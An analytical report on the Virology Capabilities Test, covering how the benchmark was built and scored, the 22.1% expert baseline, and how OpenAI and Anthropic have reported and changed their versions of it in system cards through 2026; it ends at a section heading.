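# Virology Capabilities Test scores in AI developers' system cards

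## What the Virology Capabilities Test asks, how it is scored and how experts did

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, is a set of 322 questions about virology lab experiments that have failed or given puzzling results. It measures how much practical help a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give a virologist whose experiment is not working. According to Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built the test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC.

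Many of the published scores appear in system cards. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report published with a new model that describes its capabilities, the dangers the developer tested for and the safeguards it added. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (June 2025) looked at what eight companies had published about biology. Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions that a program can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was one of the three most common benchmarks, sometimes under its earlier name, VMQA. Ho and Berg found most of the other evaluations nearly impossible to interpret from outside because the companies gave so little detail. With a benchmark, a reader can at least look at sample questions and compare companies' scores.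 By February 2026, SecureBio could list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies that had cited its benchmarks in model cards or risk frameworks (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*).

Developers pay attention to virology because the same skill serves both vaccine research and weapons work. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who co-wrote the test, told Chow that people who tried to make biological weapons often failed because they lacked the right expertise. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, compares the few hundred virologists from top programmes who have had such skills with the hundreds of millions of people who can open a chatbot. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on a stricter tier of safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would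 help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons.

The companies also helped bring the test about. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, recalls that its AI programme started because AI firms wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. His note accompanies Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, supported the VCT.

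### How SecureBio built the questions

Older biology benchmarks mostly tested the kind of facts that appear in exams, which language models had been good at for some time. Help with lab work is harder to measure. A virologist with a failed experiment has to interpret an ambiguous result, often by eye, and then decide what to change. Much of the knowledge this takes passes between colleagues and never reaches a textbook. SecureBio's account of the project, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, calls such knowledge tacit and presents the VCT as an attempt to measure it.

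Donoughe told Chow that a typical question reads like a message to a more experienced colleague. The writer describes growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell, under stated conditions and for a stated time, says that something has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. Many questions include a picture, which often carries information missing from the text. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's AI team, called the test "pretty limited" because it covers a single turn of conversation, so the model cannot ask, for example, what the cells looked like the day before.

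To write the questions, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience; the average turned out to be just under six years. Many of them joined after an email from the team, and others after the team went to the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology and talked to dozens of virologists in person. In the end 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions, drawn from problems in their own laboratories. (AI Frontiers puts the number of experts at 57, perhaps counting only those whose questions survived.)

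Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Next, people without expertise in virology tried to answer the questions with the help of web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. This left 322 of the 500-odd submissions. Of the remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only, so a developer who reports a score on just the text-only subset leaves out more than two thirds of the test.

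Besides keeping out trivia, the search filter removed the questions on which a search engine is most useful. This made the test harder for anyone who relies on one, including the experts in the human baseline.

SecureBio designed the VCT to cover methods with dual-use potential and methods closely related to them. It left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to include. The remaining techniques are standard ones that laboratories use every day for harmless research, and SecureBio states that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. A high score is evidence that a model can troubleshoot virology. The test cannot directly show whether the model would do equally well on the excluded material, though SecureBio argues that troubleshooting skill applies as much to dangerous methods as to benign ones.

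The full set of questions is not public. According to a mirror of the benchmark's website, *Virology Capabilities Test*, SecureBio offers it free on request to any organisation with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, including model developers, universities and government agencies, subject to export restrictions. Anthropic or Google can therefore run the test in-house, with their own settings and without outside observers. SecureBio has since revised the questions, and the newer version, VCT-v2, has 279.

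### Answer formats and the value of a guess

SecureBio wrote the questions so that testers can pose them in more than one format. In the multiple-response format, the model sees four to ten statements and has to pick out all the true ones. In the single-answer format, it chooses the one correct option among several. In the open-ended format, it writes its own answer, which a grader checks against a rubric listing the points a good answer must contain.

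SecureBio recommends multiple-response, and its scoring rule is strict. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, writes the rule out in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of true statements for question $i$, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selected. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit. If a question has three true statements, a model scores 0 for selecting only two of them or for selecting all three and a false one. In Reflection's runs, a refusal to answer also counted as wrong.

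The chance of guessing correctly depends on the format. On a single-answer question with five options, a blind guess succeeds one time in five, or 20%. In the multiple-response format, each of the five statements may be true or false, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible selections, and only one is right. A blind guess therefore succeeds one time in 32, or about 3%, if every combination is allowed, and one time in 31 if the guesser knows that at least one statement is true. If every combination is allowed, the chance is 1 in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten.

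Partial knowledge also helps less in the multiple-response format. A test-taker who can rule out two of the five options but has no idea about the other three has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly in the single-answer format. In the multiple-response format the chance is one in eight, because there are eight ways to mark the remaining three statements.

The same arithmetic applies to people and models that know something about the subject. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all five right is $p^5$. A person who is right about 74% of statements then scores about 22% on five-statement questions, and a person who is right about 85% scores about 44%. Those two scores happen to be close to the expert average and the best model's result at launch, respectively. The calculation is rough, because real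 judgments are not independent and the number of statements varies, but it shows how exact matching can turn a moderate difference in judgment into a doubling of the score.

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited ten people without virology training, with backgrounds such as English literature, psychology and film. The recruits worked on a sample of 60 VCT questions with the internet but no language model, and had up to an hour and a half for each question. They got 5.1% right, which is not far above blind guessing, so the search filter seems to have worked.

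Ho and Berg compared the tables of results in the paper that introduced the test and found that models did better with ordinary single-answer multiple choice and with open-ended answers than with multiple-response. The experts answered in the multiple-response format, so comparing a model's single-answer score with the expert average overstates the model's performance relative to the experts'.

### How the experts reached 22.1%

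The human figure that system cards quote most often is 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists. SecureBio obtained it in the following way.

Each virologist first declared their areas of expertise, and SecureBio then gave them questions only from those areas. SecureBio wanted to know how virologists do on the methods they consider among their strongest, which is a more generous comparison than asking everyone about everything. According to AI Frontiers, the experts had neither written nor reviewed the questions they received.

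They then worked through their sets. Zhang and colleagues, describing the expert baselines of several benchmarks together, say that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource they found helpful except language models and colleagues. Web search was allowed, and so were papers and manuals. SecureBio graded the answers by the exact-match rule, and the average came to 22.1%. (Zhang and colleagues give 22.2%.)

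The experts got fewer than one in four questions right, which seems strange given that they had years of laboratory experience, were answering in their own specialities and could use the internet.

The format partly explains the experts' low score. By the rough arithmetic above, a person who judges about three in four statements correctly would score 22%, which reflects considerable knowledge but falls well short of mastery. The search filter explains some of the rest, because it had already removed the questions that experts could have answered with the help of the internet.

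The experts in the baseline were also not allowed to ask colleagues. In SecureBio's account, a virologist describes troubleshooting during a PhD as showing several people your cells or gels, telling them what you are thinking of doing next, and benefiting from the two to twenty years each has spent on some variation of the technique. The virologist writes that the VCT simulates precisely this experience, but the rule left the experts with less help than a virologist would have in an ordinary laboratory. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $37,000 for a study of how groups of experts do on the test, because it considered groups a useful comparison for AI alongside individuals working alone (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*).

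SecureBio explains the experts' low average by how the answer key was made. It says every scenario represents the consensus of a few virologists about the right way to solve a problem. An individual expert who answers differently may be wrong, or may have learned the technique in a laboratory that does it another way. SecureBio takes the low average to mean that single experts are worse than it had expected at identifying what their peers would agree on. It says language models are surprisingly good at this because they have absorbed papers, forum posts and patents from the whole field. SecureBio calls this "the wisdom of the crowd", accessed through the model.

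That seems right as far as it goes, and it fits something Donoughe wrote later, when leaving as director of SecureBio's AI group. Donoughe wrote that, when studied carefully, scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how far they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics. Both habits would lower the baseline. If virologists overrate themselves, they will declare some areas where they are weaker than they think, and their tailored question sets will include questions from those areas. If they overrate the agreement in their field, a question can look settled to its author and reviewers even though other virologists would disagree about the answer.

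The remaining possibility is that some of the answer keys are wrong. SecureBio found a few cases where AI models consistently gave a different answer from the experts, and took them as a sign that expert knowledge was becoming a less reliable yardstick. Ho and Berg also describe the questions as so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. But because the questions had been reviewed so much, they thought it implausible that errors could affect anything like half the test. Wrong keys may have lowered the experts' scores somewhat, but they are a poor explanation for an average as low as 22.1%.

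### Accuracy, the expert percentile and the results at launch

The experts averaged 22.1% on tailored subsets of the questions, while a model usually answers all of them. Subtracting the expert average from a model's score therefore compares results on different sets of questions.

SecureBio's second measure, the expert percentile, avoids this problem. It compares each virologist's score with the model's score on the questions that virologist answered. The percentile is the share of virologists the model outscores, so a model at the 94th percentile outscored 94% of them.

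Accuracy and percentile can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose three virologists each answer a different set of ten questions and get 2, 2 and 4 right. If Model A gets 3 right in every set, its accuracy is 30% and it beats two of the three experts. If Model B gets 1, 1 and 10 right, its accuracy is 40% but it beats only one expert, because ten of its twelve correct answers are in a single speciality, where five would have been enough to win. The percentile also gives more weight to questions that appear in many experts' sets and none to questions that appear in no set, whereas accuracy counts every question once.

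This happened with the real models. The table combines the leaderboard from the benchmark's website with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures from SecureBio's account of the project. The leaderboard comes from a mirror copy, but its numbers for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match SecureBio's account, and AI Frontiers gives the same percentile for o1.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Expert percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8 | 94 |
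| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 81 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 37.0 | 86 |
| OpenAI o1 | 35.4 | 89 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6 | 75 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8 | 78 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 Preview | 28.3 | 61 |
| Expert virologists | 22.1 | – |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 18.8 | 47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second by accuracy, followed by o4-mini and o1, but the order of these three reverses by percentile, where o1 is eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude models also swap places. Four of the eight models have the same rank on both measures, with o3 first, o4-mini third and the two weakest models last. Which model did better on the VCT could therefore depend on the measure, even in the results released with the test, for which one team ran all the models.

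GPT-4o's accuracy is below the expert average, and it must be the exception in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which reported that all but one of the leading models had outperformed the experts. Cai said that GPT-4o matched the median virologist, and its percentile of 47 is consistent with this. (AI Frontiers gives 53, and also has o3 at 95 where SecureBio has 94.) Both statements can be true, because a few strong experts may have raised the average above the typical expert's score, or GPT-4o may have done better on the questions the experts were assigned than on the rest of the test. Whether a model beats the experts therefore depends on whether it is compared with their average or their median.

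Another limitation is that the percentile's precision depends on how many virologists took part in the baseline, which SecureBio's account does not give. If there were forty, each would account for 2.5 percentile points, and the gap between o4-mini and o1 would equal about one person.

All of these models are now old, and their launch results matter mainly as a baseline for later scores. The headline figures in April 2025 were 43.8% (94th percentile) for o3 and 37.6% (81st percentile) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SecureBio was more surprised that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert, more than a year before anyone published a test that could show it. Models were therefore ahead of the median expert before OpenAI and others released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Scores could also rise quickly within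 a single product line. Chow reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 26.9% in its June 2024 version to 33.6% in its October 2024 version.

According to Chow, the researchers sent the companies the results months before publication. xAI responded in February 2025 with a draft risk framework that acknowledged the work and named safeguards the company might use for virology questions. OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 and o4-mini with new protections against biological misuse. Anthropic included VCT results in its recent system cards but did not propose specific measures in response.

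## OpenAI: virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio

OpenAI runs SecureBio's questions in-house and reports the results under its own name for the test, usually Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology ("multimodal" because some questions include an image). Between July 2025 and September 2026, the company changed the answer format and the number of questions, and twice changed the human score it compares models with. GPT-6 Astra's score of 55.8%, from September 2026, is therefore hard to compare with any score OpenAI published in mid-2025.

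*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that OpenAI worries about this skill because help with wet-lab troubleshooting can be risky if it reaches people who would misuse it. OpenAI trains its public models to withhold such detail, which also lowers their scores, since a model that refuses a question cannot answer it correctly.

### Single-answer questions and a 40% baseline

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the same month SecureBio published the VCT. Both models could edit images while reasoning, for example by cropping them, which is useful on the VCT because most of its questions include an image. OpenAI was then using a single-answer version of the questions. It wrote in the GPT-5 card of August 2025 that its earlier cards had reported a "single-select variant".

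ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, followed in July 2025. OpenAI tested it on 350 "fully held-out" questions from SecureBio, which do not appear in the training data. The company used a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, and let it browse. The agent did no better than earlier models, but every model OpenAI tested, including GPT-4o from 2024, scored above the 40% that the company called the average human baseline. OpenAI gave the models' scores only in a chart and did not give a source for the 40%.

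In the same card, OpenAI warned that a model with web access may find an answer online instead of working it out, which would inflate its score. Scores on the virology questions were not visibly higher with browsing, which is what one would expect if SecureBio's search filter worked.

### The switch to multiple-response

A month later, the GPT-5 card reported a human baseline of 22.1%. OpenAI explained that SecureBio had updated the test to a harder "multi-select" version (OpenAI's term for the multiple-response format), and that it was now plotting this version on SecureBio's recommendation. The set still had 350 questions, which OpenAI now credited to both SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. All the models on the chart scored above the new baseline.

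The experts had not become half as good. Suppose a test-taker knows a share $k$ of the answers outright and guesses blindly on the rest. With five options and one correct answer, a score of 40% means

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.40, \qquad k = 0.25.$$

In the multiple-response format with five statements, a blind guess succeeds one time in 32, and a score of 22.1% gives a $k$ of about 0.20. On this crude model, then, the two baselines stand for roughly the same knowledge, a quarter of the answers in one case and a fifth in the other. (OpenAI did not give the number of options in its single-answer version, and real knowledge is rarely all or nothing.)

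The change can make a comparison between the July and August cards misleading. In SecureBio's own run, which OpenAI reprinted in the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% in the multiple-response format. That is nearly double the average expert's 22.1% in that format, but it would look like a tie if compared with the old baseline of 40%. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and apply the 22.1% baseline to the single-answer version, where random guessing among five options would score almost as high.

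GPT-4o scored above the average human in OpenAI's July 2025 chart, but in SecureBio's launch results it scored 18.8%, below the experts' 22.1%. The question sets may have differed slightly, but the difference in format is the obvious explanation.

OpenAI also called the 22.1% a median in the GPT-5 card. It is a mean, and the company's 2026 cards label it correctly. The error is harmless for most models, but GPT-4o's launch result looks worse against the mean than against the median.

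### Scores in 2026

The first exact scores appear in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), which covers a biology research model that only approved organisations can use. The card lists the test as Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting and gives no question count or human baseline. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 51.2%. GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI built it from, scored 53.7%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 55.3%.

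GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the biology model, scored lowest. OpenAI explains that it did not specifically train the model on virology or on the creation of biological threats. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer, scored less than two percentage points higher than GPT-5.5.

The new name did not bring a new format. OpenAI had moved to multiple-response ten months earlier, under the old name, and it went back to the old name in July 2026 without changing the format again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the fullest description so far. It gives the number of questions as 350, some of them with an image, and confirms that OpenAI scores them by SecureBio's exact-match rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, scored 55.5%. (SecureBio's separate run came out close to this, at about 54% according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6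 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.)

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna for ChatGPT, both tested at their maximum reasoning effort. Both passed the company's threshold, and the scores again appear only in a chart. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 322 questions and a score of 55.78% for Astra, or 63.11% after an adjustment for refusals.

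| System card | Questions | Format | Model tested | Score (%) | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 350 | Single-answer | Helpful-only, with browsing | Chart only | 40% (average) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 350 | Multiple-response | GPT-5 models | Chart only | 22.1% (average) |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Not given | Multiple-response | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 51.2 | None |
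| | | | GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | |
| | | | GPT-5.5 Pro | 55.3 | |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 350 | Multiple-response | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5 | 31% (threshold) |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | 350 | Multiple-response | New Sol and Luna | Chart only | 31% (threshold) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 322 | Multiple-response | GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 | 31% (threshold) |

The score rose by about two points from GPT-5.5 in April to GPT-6 Astra in September. Either of the changes described next could hide or produce a difference of that size.

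### 350 questions or 322

OpenAI's figure of 350 questions never matched the published VCT, which has 322. OpenAI does not explain the difference, or why its number changed in September 2026. Its August and September descriptions of the test are otherwise almost identical, with the same scoring rule, expert figures and threshold, so the two sets are very probably versions of the same test. SecureBio may have given OpenAI a 350-question version before it finished removing questions. Or OpenAI may already have been running the 322 questions while its text still said 350.

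GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.5% on 350 questions is about 194 correct answers. If OpenAI did drop 28 of those questions between the two cards, Sol's score on the remaining 322 could be anywhere from 51.6%, if it got all 28 right, to 60.3%, if it got them all wrong. The true effect is probably much smaller, but the 0.3-point difference between Sol and Astra is no evidence that Astra is better at virology.

### Three ways to count a refusal

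OpenAI noticed that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of its biology tests. To avoid underestimating what the model knows, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound. This raised the score on the virology questions from 55.78% to 63.11%, so Astra must have refused about 7% of them, or roughly 24 questions.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out altogether. Applied to OpenAI's figures, its method would give

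$$\frac{55.78}{100 - 7.33} \approx 60.2\%.$$

The same answers can thus score 56%, 60% or 63%. SecureBio's run of a pre-release Astra scored 57.8% by this method, which is higher than OpenAI's raw score but lower than OpenAI's result would be if counted the same way.

Astra's adjusted score of 63.1% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.5%, because OpenAI gave no adjusted virology score for Sol. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. The results for two models in earlier cards should contain few or no refusals, because OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent as a helpful-only model and trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions.

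### Where the 31% threshold comes from

By July 2026 OpenAI had stopped using the average expert as its bar. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that SecureBio tested 36 virologists, whose mean score was 22.1%, and that "the 78th percentile scored 30.8%". It rounds the latter figure to 31% and uses it to estimate an 80th-percentile expert's score.

The eight model percentiles SecureBio published at launch in April 2025 are consistent with a group of 36 experts. Each corresponds to a whole number of people out of 36, from GPT-4o's 47 (17 people) to o3's 94 (34 people), so one virologist accounts for about 2.8 percentile points.

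The other two numbers also appear in the launch results, both on the line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an accuracy of 30.8% and an expert percentile of 78. The match is probably not a coincidence. If OpenAI took its figures from that line, then 30.8% is the score of a language model that beat 28 of the 36 experts, and not necessarily the score of any expert at the 78th percentile.

That would make the threshold less firm than it looks, because accuracy does not correspond exactly to expert percentile. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which placed it in the 81st percentile. Based on the launch results, the accuracy that corresponds to outperforming 80% of experts could be anywhere from about 31% to about 38%. OpenAI's 2026 models score well above this range, so the uncertainty does not affect them, but it would matter for a small or open-weight model that scored in the mid-thirties.

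Recent models' lead also looks smaller when measured against the new threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 24 points above the threshold, compared with 33 points above the average expert.

### What OpenAI's comparability warning covers

OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that scores from outside the table shown "should generally not be considered directly comparable" to the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The August update and the GPT-6 Astra card contain nearly the same sentence.

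In all three, the warning is about a set of tests called Production Benchmarks, which measure whether a model responds safely to difficult requests about subjects such as self-harm, extremism or sexual content. The warning does not cover the biology evaluations, but the same reasons apply to them, because their dataset and the treatment of refusals both changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states in its general remarks that comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. The later 2026 cards repeat this. A figure for GPT-5.5 in a newer card may therefore describe a slightly different version of the model. The note does not cover changes in the questions.

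OpenAI's clearest notice of a change to the virology test is in the GPT-5 card, which reports the move from single-select to multi-select. OpenAI was more thorough when it replaced a set of hacking challenges for the ChatGPT agent card. It stated that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones, estimated that models did 30–50% worse on the new set, and ran o3 and o4-mini again to provide a baseline. A similar paragraph in September 2026 about the virology questions would have settled most of the doubts raised here.

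*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), an outside review, checked model reports against a list of reporting criteria called STREAM. It found that different developers also sometimes report the same benchmark differently, with variants of the VCT as an example. Reporting was also uneven within the o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory benchmark and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats.

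### The test and OpenAI's "High capability" decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it can help experts create new threats or carry out the whole process of creating a threat without people.

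ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this domain. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but acted as a precaution because its previous models were already close to the threshold and the new one was a small improvement on them. OpenAI can hardly have based that judgment of improvement on the virology test, because the agent scored no higher on it than its predecessors. The 40% baseline could not have been the threshold either, since GPT-4o also scored above it and OpenAI had never treated GPT-4o as High.

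The reasoning for GPT-5 was similar. OpenAI described the model as on the cusp of High capability and gave organisational readiness as its main reason, meaning that it wanted the safeguards in place before a later update made them necessary. In 2025, a virology result above the expert baseline was therefore one of several pieces of background evidence and was not the deciding factor.

By mid-2026, the test had a more formal role as one of four that OpenAI used to measure practical laboratory skill, each with a threshold. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of this skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The following results for Astra are from OpenAI's system card.

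| Test | Threshold (%) | Astra, raw score (%) | Astra, refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published protocols) | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above their thresholds and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It reached the same count and conclusion for GPT-5.6. The company also considers red-teaming (attempts by experts to get dangerous help out of the model), outside testing and earlier studies in real laboratories, and it says further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

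The virology result is one of the stronger parts of this case. Astra passes the virology test with or without an adjustment for refusals, but it passes the tacit-knowledge test only with one. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are at or near saturation, the point at which a test stops distinguishing between models, and is considering retiring both. If it does, the virology test will be the only remaining test that Astra passed, with a score well above the threshold. Astra scored below the threshold on the other remaining test, ProtocolQA.

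The effect of a single test on the rating depends on how OpenAI combines the results. In the August update, OpenAI mentions a "majority rule" for the tests of Critical capability, and it skipped one of the three because the other two were already below their thresholds. If the same rule holds for High, a virology score below 31% would have meant two of four tests passed instead of three. No recent OpenAI model has scored anywhere near that low. Sol, Terra and Luna all passed in July 2026, and with GPT-5.6 OpenAI gave smaller members of a model family a High rating for the first time. Because even the smallest new model clears the threshold, passing can support a High rating but cannot help OpenAI decide which of its models needs the strongest safeguards.

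Some of the company's newer biology tests measure research ability instead. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlights several that were new to the author. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support, and in another it runs weeks of simulated laboratory work without further instructions. Turner does not discuss the virology questions, but the tests were selected for being new, so this omission is not evidence that OpenAI has dropped the questions.

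## Anthropic: Claude's scores and the expert average

Anthropic has changed its version of the test less than OpenAI has. Since May 2025 it has compared Claude with the same human score, the experts' average of 22.1%, and included questions with images. It uses the multiple-response format, which it calls "multiple select". Claude's best published score rose from about 41% for Claude Opus 4 to nearly 60% in the summer of 2026, and every Claude model in the table below scored well above the threshold. Anthropic does not give the number of questions in its descriptions of the test, so it is unclear whether Claude answers all 322.

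### Scores from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it showed their VCT results only in a chart. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scored lower. Anthropic already considered the test saturated, meaning that the expert average was no longer an informative threshold, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten it. The test could still distinguish between models, and Claude's scores have since risen by about 17 points.

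Claude Opus 4.1, a small update, followed in August. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) has no VCT score for it, and Anthropic explains that it gave low priority to tests that were already saturated. The VCT returned a month later in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which gives exact scores for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and says that Anthropic now included the test mostly to compare models.

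In February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic left out the tests that had saturated during its work on Opus 4.5 and could no longer rule anything in or out. It dropped two of the four tests it had used for the same purpose in November: a set of questions about biological weapons and a general laboratory benchmark. It kept the VCT, although it had called that test saturated nine months earlier. Anthropic gave no specific reason, but said it was running some of these older tests mostly to compare with previous models.

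The table gives the scores as percentages. The last two columns show the results from before and after September 2026, when Anthropic updated the software that runs the test.

| Model | System card with the score | Before the update (%) | After the update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 41.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 42.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 39.7 | – |
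| Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 47.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 48.3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 57 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 47 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, June 2026; Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 56 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Opus 5, July 2026 | 45 | – |
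| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5, July 2026; Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 59 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | – | 58 |

The largest increase came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It scored 57.4% according to hugobowne's summary *Section 2*, nine points more than Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 4.8 scored three points below Opus 4.7 and one point below Opus 4.6.

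The figure for Opus 4.8 is corrected. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a small number of failed tool calls had affected its earlier biology tests of Opus 4.8. It published revised scores and described the effect as very minor.

Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so the September figures may not be Claude's current best.

### The best result from several versions of a model

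Anthropic tests the model it releases and several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some of these snapshots are helpful-only. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says it reports the highest score any snapshot achieved on each test, to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. It did the same for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

Including helpful-only versions keeps refusals from lowering the result. In SecureBio's own testing, Opus 4 was one of two models that refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two other biology tests.

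The highest score is less suitable for ranking models because picking the best of several snapshots tends to inflate the score through luck, which doesn't happen when a developer tests a single version. If five snapshots are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best one will score about 2.3 points above their true level on average. Anthropic does not give the number of snapshots or the size of the random variation, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

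It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic says in the card that it ran all these evaluations on the final snapshot. A few pages later, it says that refusals lowered the scores on the group of tests that includes the VCT, so several of the reported results come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that version refused a small fraction of biology tasks.

The cards also leave some uncertainty about the prompts. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used 10-shot prompting, which puts ten example questions with their answers before the one the model has to solve. Examples can help under an exact-match rule because they show the model roughly how many statements tend to be true. Anthropic's descriptions of the test for Opus 4.5 and later models do not mention examples.

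Claude probably had web search too. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it gave its models search and research tools on tests of knowledge, and it describes the VCT as one. Web search probably made little difference because of SecureBio's search filter.

### The software update of September 2026

For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' thinking and effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers. It also retested Opus 5, which dropped from 59% to 55%, and Mythos 5, which rose from 56% to 59%. Mythos 5 went from three points behind Opus 5 to four points ahead, although neither model had changed.

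Anthropic judged that the new version "maintains parity" with the old one. This is true of the two models' average, which went from 57.5% to 57%, but not of their order, which changed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for the risk it is assessing, which seems right because both models score more than 30 points above the threshold.

Outside readers can easily read too much into such gaps. In *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on the July card, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it made sense that Opus 5 did well on virology, because the subject seemed to consist of separate steps that do not need the qualities of a very large model. This is plausible, but Opus 5's advantage on the VCT was gone two months later. A lead of three or four points between two Claude models can come from the settings or from chance, so it does not need an explanation specific to virology.

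### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

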